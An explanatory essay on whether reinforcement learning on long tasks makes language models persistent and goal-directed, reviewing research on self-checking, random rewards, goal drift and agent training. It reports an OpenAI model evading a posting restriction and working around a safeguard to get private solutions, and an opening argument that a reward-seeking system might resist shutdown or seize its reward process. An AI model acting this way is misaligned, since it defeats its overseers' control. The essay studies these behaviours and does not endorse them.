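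The prediction is also less reassuring when episodes last a month rather than an hour. As Carlsmith points out, a system that seeks reward within a month-long episode has an incentive to help take control of the reward process if doing so would increase its reward before the month ends. In the grid game, the agent blocked the camera once its credit span was long enough for the second box to count. A system that steers toward its score over a month can treat a person who tries to shut it down in the second week as an obstacle, even if it is indifferent to everything that happens after the month ends.

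## Backtracking and self-checking in models trained only on correct answers

In each training episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote one answer to one question without using tools. But an answer can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves room to make a mistake, notice it and start again. DeepSeek's researchers reported in January 2025, and later in *Nature*, that the model did this more and more as training went on, although they never rewarded it for it.

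### What DeepSeek reported

On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model it started from, on 500 MATH questions. The average correct answer had grown from 621 characters to 4,965. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "retry", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000,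 and spiked after step 8,000.

These figures need some care. If the researchers counted words per answer, the share of the text spent on second thoughts may not have risen, since the answers had grown about eightfold. At step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after which both answer length and scores jumped.

The best-known example is what *DeepSeek-R1* describes as an "aha moment". A partly trained version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. In the part of the second attempt that the paper prints, the model squares both sides twice, as it did in the first, so the example shows it interrupting itself but not finding a different method.

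Even so, the training run looks like a small example of the selection argument. The obstacles are the model's own errors, which nobody can list in advance. As with the fixed routine and the re-routing policy, small differences add up. With a 3% chance of an error at each of 20 steps, a model that never corrects its errors reaches the right answer 54% of the time, and one that repairs half of them reaches it 74% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer therefore favors checking, even though checking isn't rewarded directly. Critics mostly accept this, but question whether training produced the habits or only strengthened ones the model already had.

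### Habits that were already there

DeepSeek's own account gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning alone produced these behaviors. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that it saw a large amount of written reasoning. They say this let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and improve the good ones.

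Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that, even before any reinforcement learning, it wrote remarks such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." They counted such remarks with a list of telltale phrases and the judgment of another language model, using each to check the other. The model reflected more often after reinforcement learning, but the base model already did so a fair amount.

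Smaller models show the same behavior. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes reflected on its own reasoning, though much less often than a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that models with no reinforcement learning could correct their own incorrect reasoning when given it back followed by "Wait,".

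By contrast, *SRPO* (2025) reports little evidence of checking early in training and clear growth in reflection and backtracking later, and concludes that the model developed an ability to verify its work. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the update rule can strengthen a habit so rare that it looks absent in a small sample. For example, a habit found in 1% of a model's answers shows up in only about 15% of batches of 16 answers.

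The most thorough work on the question, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. It examined 18 runs of reinforcement learning on correct answers, all starting from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place. The table shows four of the comparisons and an experiment in which the researchers first taught a model the word.

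| Starting model | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3-7B, which already used the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned on 512 solutions containing "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

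In OLMo-3, whose developers release copies from every stage of training, the word was almost absent after the main stage of pretraining. It became common in a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning.

Training on correct answers left the word "wait" absent in some models, multiplied its use in another and eliminated it in another. Results differed even between runs from the same base model, OLMo-3. The developers' run had raised the rate to 1.58 times its starting level by step 400, while Kou and colleagues' run, which used a different recipe, lowered it to 0.81 times. So the reward alone doesn't determine whether a model picks up this way of writing. These rates don't show whether the reward determines how a model solves problems, because a model can reconsider a step without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one replication of DeepSeek's training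 in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without such phrases.

### Supplying the habits by hand

If training mainly strengthens existing habits, giving a model useful habits beforehand should make training work better. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

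They looked for four habits:

- Verification means checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking means abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining means working back from the target.

They then trained two pretrained models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. Both started at a similarly low level, but Qwen already showed the habits, especially the first two, while Llama mostly didn't. In further runs, they "primed" Llama by first fine-tuning it on solutions written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet.

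| Model before reinforcement learning | Countdown accuracy afterward |
|---|---|
| Qwen | About 60% |
| Llama | About 30% |
| Llama, primed with solutions showing all four habits | At least as good as Qwen |
| Llama, primed with the same habits and wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
| Llama, primed with empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |

The last row shows that extra text alone didn't help, and the row above it shows that the habits mattered more than correct answers. Llama also improved as much as Qwen when Gandhi and colleagues continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in these habits.

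One weakness is that a language model identified the habits. When Kou and colleagues had two language models rate 60 sentences for signs of revision, one reported a decrease during training where human experts found an increase. But the accuracy figures don't depend on a language model's judgment. A more important limit is that each run lasted only 250 steps, with four attempts per question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps with 16 attempts per question, so a longer run might have brought out habits that were very rare in Llama.

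In the same experiment, reinforcement learning after priming with all four habits strengthened backtracking and verification. It weakened the other two, including backward chaining, the habit that most plainly starts from the desired outcome. Backward chaining did survive when priming had paired it with backtracking alone, so the result may depend on which other habits the model was primed with. In a small puzzle, an agent can keep working toward the target by trial and error, testing one combination after another, much as the XLand agent moved objects around until its goal was satisfied.

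Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. Counting only verbal checks would have suggested that it had become less persistent.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Another way to test whether training adds anything is to give the untrained model more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

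The trained models were better at $k=1$, some by nearly 30%. As $k$ grew to tens or hundreds, the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version at $k=128$.

Training can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. For example, its success rate might rise from 20% to 90% on the first and fall from 2% to 0.1% on the second.

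| Model | Average success with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 56% |

With 128 independent attempts, even a 2% chance per attempt gives about a 92% chance of at least one correct answer. Lucky guesses could inflate the figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the trained model to 23. Some of the untrained model's correct solutions to the hardest AIME problems were long and reflective.

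They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from, and are limited by, the base model. This only partly refutes the selection argument. Premise 1 predicts that training will turn a route that worked once in fifty attempts into one that works most of the time. That reliability matters because a system acting in the world seldom gets 128 independent attempts with a checker to pick out the good one. But while training made the models more reliable on some problems, it made them less likely to stumble on a solution to others. This narrowing counts against expecting training to produce ever more ways around obstacles.

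Some evidence suggests that training can go further. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards on a new set of calculation problems. The trained model did better with ordinary answers than the untrained model did with the best of 16. Sixteen answers is far fewer than 128, so this result doesn't overturn Yue and colleagues' finding.

### New combinations of old skills

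Training might also produce a new ability by combining skills the model already has, as Lifan Yuan and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. For instance, a model may already be able to check an answer and to solve a problem another way, but learn to do one after the other only through training.

*Composition-RL* (2026) describes training models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Researchers then tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary problems got 40.3% right, and one trained on pairs got 69.4%. For 30-billion-parameter models, the figures were 58.5% and 78.4%. The models trained on pairs had learned something about chaining that extended to longer chains than they had practiced.

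*Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on algebra problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Reinforcement learning improved performance on these chains when the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not when it had included only single problems, even though the model could do each part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' results and suggests that some examples of combining skills may be necessary.

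If this holds more widely, training can extend re-routing to longer and harder cases, but it needs at least a few examples to start from. Language models probably have such examples, because they are trained on millions of accounts of people solving problems.

### Rewards assigned at random

The arguments so far assume that scores rose because of the reward, but a 2025 result challenged that. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

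In the basic update rule, this shouldn't happen. If a coin toss decides the reward, retrying and stopping earn the same on average, so the average push toward either is zero. Any improvement must come from something else in the procedure, in the model or in the test. The explanations on offer are:

- **Clipping.** DeepSeek's method and its relatives limit how far an update can change the probability of a token. This may favor what the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the form of code.
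- **Memorized test questions.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of them. Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%.
- **The strength of the starting model.** Researchers who favor this explanation consider the effect of clipping too small and have found gains in some other models.

The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On the newly built calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise traced much of the improvement to memorized problems. On a cleaner benchmark, the model made small gains on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may have learned only the expected format.

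A model's score can depend heavily on the prompt template. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no further training, solved 0% of MATH-500 with DeepSeek's template, 50.6% with its own template and 69.0% with no template. The difference between the last two scores is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. The very low starting scores in some reinforcement-learning runs, including those in Kou and colleagues' table, may therefore make the models seem to have learned more than they did.

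*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random rewards as a way to find out what a model can already nearly do. On this account, the prompt brings out useful behavior, and some random updates happen to reinforce it. The dispute isn't over, but random rewards are a useful control. To credit outcome-based training with a new habit, researchers should show that the habit doesn't also grow under random rewards.

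### Does "wait" mean that something is wrong?

A model that steers toward the right answer should change course when it has made a mistake, whereas one that has only learned a style of writing would express second thoughts whether or not there was a reason. To tell these apart, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

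| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to object with "wait" after a real error and slightly more likely to do so when there was no error, so its use of the word depends at least partly on whether there is an error. But errors are usually rarer than correct steps. If one step in ten is wrong, only about 24% of the uses of "wait" after training follow a real error, compared with 21% before. The test stops at the objection, so it doesn't show how often the model fixed the error.

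Other evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to the same question with and without reflection, and in nearly half the cases the reflective answers were no more accurate. The comparison could understate the value of reflection, because a model may reflect more often when it has made a mistake. Kou and colleagues cite research finding that reflection after a model has reached an answer mostly confirms it, and that suppressing words like "wait" reduces trained models' performance only slightly.

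When the reward depends only on the final answer, checking a step that turns out to be correct barely reduces the reward. Training can therefore favor a model that checks too often, even if most of its checks find no error.

### What happens when length matters

Some of the extra length comes from a flaw in how training weights tokens, not from persistence. DeepSeek's method, like some others, gives each token less weight in a longer attempt. Liu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer four times as long is penalized a quarter as much per token, so the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this weighting, its wrong answers became substantially shorter and its accuracy did not suffer. Its answers still grew longer as its reward rose, so the flaw doesn't explain all of the growth.

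A limit on length penalizes long answers, since an unfinished answer gets no reward. After Kou and colleagues taught a model to write "wait", 48% of its answers initially hit a limit of 3,072 tokens. Reinforcement learning cut the average answer from 2,466 tokens to 767, and "wait" disappeared. They suspected the limit was responsible, so they repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word disappeared again, even from finished answers, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

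A direct penalty on length would work like the penalty on retries. If 24% of a model's checks follow a real error and half of those correct the answer, each check adds about 0.12 to the chance of success, so training would favor checking only if the penalty for the added length were smaller than that.

### Questions that have no answer

No amount of checking can answer a question with a missing premise, such as how much Ana paid for apples at $2 each when the question doesn't say how many she bought. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models used two to four times as many tokens on such questions as they did when overthinking well-defined ones. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and quickly identified the missing premise.

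The reasoning models often identified the gap early but were slow to commit to that judgment. They repeatedly returned to the question and tried to guess what the user had meant. Guessing the user's meaning is a sensible way around the obstacle, and a system steering toward an answer might do it. Rereading the same question without learning anything new looks more like a writing habit that no longer serves a purpose. The models did both, so their behavior doesn't settle which description fits better.

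The reward explains why the models found it hard to stop. If every training question has an answer, "this can't be answered" always earns zero, while a guess earns something whenever it is right. The reward also doesn't distinguish persistence that helps the person asking from persistence that only delays an honest reply. Developers could change this by including unanswerable questions in training and rewarding the model for identifying them, so that training also reinforces stopping at the right moment.

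## Language-model agents trained on long tasks since 2024

DeepSeek-R1-Zero only wrote text, so the only obstacles it met were its own mistakes. An agent that edits files, runs programs and searches the web can also run into a missing file, a denied permission or a server that doesn't respond. In 2023, people who disagreed about the selection argument made predictions about such agents.

### Two predictions from 2023

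When Soares wrote his post on long-horizon tasks, AI systems were poor at novel engineering projects and at writing long book series with lots of foreshadowing, and they didn't seem to want much. He called these "more-or-less the same fact" and expected them to change together. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting more, in the behaviorist sense.

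A commenter saw no reason to accept this and predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks "without having general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The commenter was 85% confident that, if so, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The commenter also expected most of the agency in real systems to come from the software around the model, which prompts it to plan, criticize its work and try again.

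Another participant objected that the bet had no measure of "tool-like", the only thing in dispute, and suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Someone else proposed the criterion that a tool has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. A calculator has none, even when it is part of a larger program that has them.

The novel contest would provide little evidence about wanting, whatever its result, because a novelist meets few obstacles that actively resist. A test of Soares's prediction would check whether models that can do longer tasks also recover more often from obstacles that nobody prepared them for, with no software prompting them to continue. A test of the commenter's prediction would check whether the same models pursue only what the current prompt asks for, and whether they stop persisting without that software.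 The agent that books train tickets keeps pursuing whatever goal the prompt names, so both sides could be right about which goals agents pursue. They disagree mainly about where an agent's persistence comes from.

### How developers train agents

To build an agent, developers usually pretrain a model, then train it to imitate demonstrations, and then improve it with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Zhang and colleagues link growing interest in this last stage to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that could also use tools.

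The worlds in published experiments are mostly far smaller than the ones Soares had in mind. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without stepping into a hole, and tasks in writing code over several turns, calling functions and querying databases. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) uses a simulated household, simple science experiments and online shopping, all described in text. *Explore More, Drift Less* uses longer tasks in simulated apps and software repair. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) mentions a project that lengthens the episodes during training, much as the robot hand's training widened its ranges.

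Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, but doesn't describe the tasks, rewards or episode lengths.

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI capabilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current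 tasks are too short.

This growth makes the 2023 predictions testable but doesn't settle them. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a four-hour task might take a model a few minutes and involve few surprises. It also records whether the model succeeded, but not how it responded to setbacks.

### Agents that keep trying

OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while the new model often kept trying and in some cases looked for ways to act outside its limits. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past a restriction meant to stop it. Earlier models gave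 up on that step. In another case, a safeguard blocked the model from obtaining other systems' private solutions to its problem, and the model worked around it and openly said so.

This is close to the behavior Soares predicted, and it extends to the measures people use to control an AI. The same model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, so OpenAI had good reason to want its persistence.

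It's less clear what the model was aiming for. In the posting case, its target came from the benchmark's instructions, so it was following one of two conflicting instructions rather than pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training the model to recall them kept it within its instructions for longer. Some of the trouble may therefore have come from the model remembering the task but forgetting the conditions on it. Forgetting can't explain the other case, though, because the model knew that it was avoiding a safeguard.

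OpenAI describes examples without saying how often they occurred. Since it built this model to keep working, the episode also can't show that persistence appears in models whose developers didn't seek it. The company paused access, added monitoring of whole runs and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity.

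Short tests provide broader but weaker evidence. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues built simple generated tests of what they call precursor capabilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Models' scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Scores on one test that takes about 10 steps predicted scores on many others that take hundreds.

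Newer and larger models are usually better at almost everything, so many pairs of tests will correlate strongly across a range of models. Arithmetic might correlate with SWE-bench too. This correlation therefore may not show that adapting to changes is related to doing long tasks. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their predictions of SWE-bench scores had large error bars.

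Some of an agent's persistence comes from the software around it, as the commenter expected. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures whether persistent agents break rules at work, creates a persistent agent without further training. It keeps the agent software's standard instructions to complete tasks, adds a sentence telling the agent not to stop until the work is done, and sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. The last step suggests that models sometimes stop early. An observer who saw only the finished work might credit the model with persistence that came from these reminders.

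### Agents that don't do their best

Other experiments measure how much of its ability a model puts into a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

$R$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimated $R_{\text{able}}$ by testing the model separately on each part of the task. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible two-block tower. Random stacking gives 15 cm, and the model's abilities would allow 17 cm. If the model builds 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

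In these tasks, a model had to measure three to five simulated blocks before building. Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, so one measurement of a 9 cm block was off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine by about 0.3 cm. Models took many measurements when estimating a height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when it was the first step toward building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

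Most of the eight models didn't use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it could do. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on goal-directedness were generally more willing to rebuild, apart from the Gemini models. The models' ranking on goal-directedness was also fairly stable across tasks, which suggests that this kind of persistence is a property of the model and not just of the prompt.

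Everitt and colleagues measured effort only toward the goal in the prompt, so a model might seem unmotivated if it has also learned to aim for short answers. They left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies, so their study provides little evidence about the agents that developers have since trained for long tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that changing a task without making it harder didn't affect one more recent agent much, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals did.

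### Agents that drift

A model might pursue a goal at first and lose it later. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Emails and news articles then pressed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering it to change. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

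All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

A harder version told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a step toward reducing emissions, and then switch. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse most agents did at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after a phase of about 90,000 tokens. But when the longest phase came with pressure from emails and news, Claude failed to sell many of the shares it already had, for a score of 0.72.

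Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- Replacing the profit phase with a single repeated token, so that the instructions were just as far back, caused much less drift in nearly every case.
- Clearing the agent's record of past steps, while leaving its portfolio as it was, removed the upward trend in drift.
- Replacing the agent's own past messages with random text made drift grow with the number of such messages.

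Their explanation is that an agent continues the pattern of its earlier behavior, though they call the evidence suggestive because many of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If they're right, an agent can look persistent for a reason unrelated to steering toward an outcome. It keeps buying profitable shares because it has been buying them, even when doing so no longer serves its goal.

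Reinforcement learning can make language agents less responsive to changes in their task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* tested this by replacing an agent's task and checking whether it still chose the action that fitted the old one. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter model more likely to do so in all three environments, and reduced the model's attention to the words stating the task. A modified method that contrasted different tasks during training reduced this tendency and raised success on unfamiliar tasks by 12.7, 4.4 and 4.1 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

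The XLand agents, by contrast, could switch goals in the middle of a game. The same world could come with many goals, so they had to attend to the goal to do well. If an agent can usually guess its task from its surroundings and its last few actions, it loses little reward by ignoring the instructions, and training does little to discourage it.

Newer models hold on to their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same simulated fund and found that recent models largely resisted drift, even under pressure. But models that started with a record of a weaker agent's drift often continued it, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Agents with a stable goal of their own would probably correct the weaker agent's mistakes, so the result suggests that most of these models take their direction partly from their context.

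### Failures that differ from one attempt to the next

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question. They then split the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average behavior, and variance, which is how much its attempts differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence.

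On SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed on each attempt. For a test that the model passes with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, made up of a squared bias of $(1-p)^2$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. The incoherence for that test is the variance divided by the error, which is $p$. The table applies this to three imaginary models with two tests each.

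| Model | Passes test A | Passes test B | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do A but never B | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Does each half the time | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Does each nearly always | 90% | 90% | 0.9 |

The best model has the most incoherent errors because it seldom fails and has no consistent way of failing. By Soares's definition, it also steers most robustly toward working code. The model with no incoherent errors may be unable to pass test B, so consistent failure isn't evidence of a wrong goal.

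Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence increased with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took, across all their tasks and models. They also compared attempts at the same question, because questions that need long reasoning are usually harder. Attempts longer than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less.

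Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue that it is very hard to make a complicated system act as an optimizer, and that variation builds up over a run unless something corrects it. On the selection argument, however, long tasks reward such correction, as they do the re-routing policy in the fifty-step task. Hägele and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of the models. They think the likely reason is better backtracking and error correction.

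Their conclusion also depends on the tasks being scored correctly. They believe theirs were, but worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error will dominate as models improve. Developers do this when they use a checkable reward that has gaps, such as an incomplete test suite.

### The same model before and after training

None of the comparisons between models shows that training on long tasks caused the difference. OpenAI's persistent model may have differed from its predecessors in size, pretraining data and software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini also differ in many ways besides their amount of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it, and they have mostly done so with open models.

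*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average score on software problems from 0.19 to 0.33, counting attempts that crashed or ran out of time as zero. The average over completed attempts alone fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Dividing the first average by the second gives the share of attempts completed, which roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. The additional completed attempts were on harder problems, which explains the lower average among completed attempts. A model trained on different data in the same project learned to work more compactly, which helped on a test of financial tasks but helped less on benchmarks that reward thoroughness.

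The gain on software problems supports premise 4 in one respect, because training on results changed how the agent spent its time on a long task. But the earlier model was running out of time rather than giving up, so training may have taught the agent to finish sooner.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* varied the number of turns allowed. As the limit got tighter, the trained models' advantage shrank, disappeared or reversed. This would happen if training had taught the agents to investigate first or to recover from mistakes, since both take extra turns. On Terminal-Bench, a more realistic benchmark of command-line tasks, trained models also stayed ahead of untrained ones as both got more attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments the untrained models eventually caught up. Training may therefore add more to what agents can do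 than to what models can do by reasoning alone, although success with more turns doesn't show which behavior improved.

*Reach or Solve?* addresses the problem that a trained agent may succeed more often because it is better at reaching useful situations or because it is better at acting once it is in one. These are hard to separate in ordinary tests because an agent's early actions determine what it faces later. For example, one agent may open the wrong cabinet and have to recover, while another never makes that mistake. Handing a partly finished task from one version of a model to the other puts both in the same situation. For the selection argument, the most useful handoff would start after a setback that blocks the usual route, since premise 3 is about recovering from trouble, not avoiding it.

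### How the predictions have turned out

Soares expected the ability to do long tasks and persistence to arrive together, and the evidence so far supports this. OpenAI found that the model it trained for long tasks did not stop at the first obstacle, although a skeptic in 2023 could reasonably have expected models to work for hours and still stop there. Soares's stronger claim, that one without the other would be extremely surprising, has received little testing because developers have been training for both at once.

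The commenter was closer to right about targets than about persistence. In the clearest cases, the agent took its target from a prompt, a benchmark's instructions or another agent's record. None of these experiments found an agent that carried one aim from task to task regardless of its instructions, though few tested for one. But reminders from the surrounding software can't explain all of the persistence, because reinforcement learning changed how well the same model used its extra turns.

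Controlling the prompt also gave less protection than Christiano's argument might suggest. OpenAI instructed the model to post only to Slack, but the model followed a different instruction it came across while working.

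## How strongly reinforcement learning reshapes a pretrained model

Agents trained for long tasks begin as text predictors, and some of what they do when blocked may come from pretraining. People write a great deal about getting past obstacles, and also about giving up, asking permission and keeping promises. How much reinforcement learning has changed the model partly determines whether an agent under pressure acts on habits it learned from this writing or on whatever the reward favored.

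### Why predicting text does not select for outcomes

In pretraining, the text already exists. At each position the model sees the real preceding tokens, and the update makes the real next token more probable:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the document. The formula looks like the REINFORCE rule with a reward of 1 for every document, but the document's writer chose the tokens, not the model. In reinforcement learning, the model's choice at step 10 affects its input at step 11 and its final reward, whereas in pretraining its prediction at position 10 can't change the token at position 11. The gradient is computed with earlier tokens held fixed, so no prediction gets credit for its later effects. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) calls this property consequence-blindness.

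Suppose every document has two words. Half are "sunny today". The other half begin with "mixed", followed equally often by each of 16 words. Pretraining minimizes the model's surprise at the real text, measured in bits. In a game, by contrast, the model writes the first word, a program adds another according to the same pattern, and the model earns a point for guessing the second word correctly.

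| Probability the model gives to "sunny" | Surprise in pretraining | Success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 bits | 53% |
| 90% | 3.74 bits | 91% |

The game favors "sunny" because it makes the future easier to predict. But pretraining penalizes the same habit, because half of the documents begin with "mixed" regardless of the model's output.

A consequence-blind model can still look ahead. To predict a strong chess player's next move, it helps to work out how the opponent would reply. Training also shapes the computation at early positions to be useful at later ones. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location before any prediction needs them. In informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI safety company, researchers blocked this preparation in models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Predictions worsened only minimally in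 the smallest model and more in larger ones, although the researchers published no figures. So a pretrained model has some foresight, but training has not rewarded it for choosing words that bring about a particular outcome.

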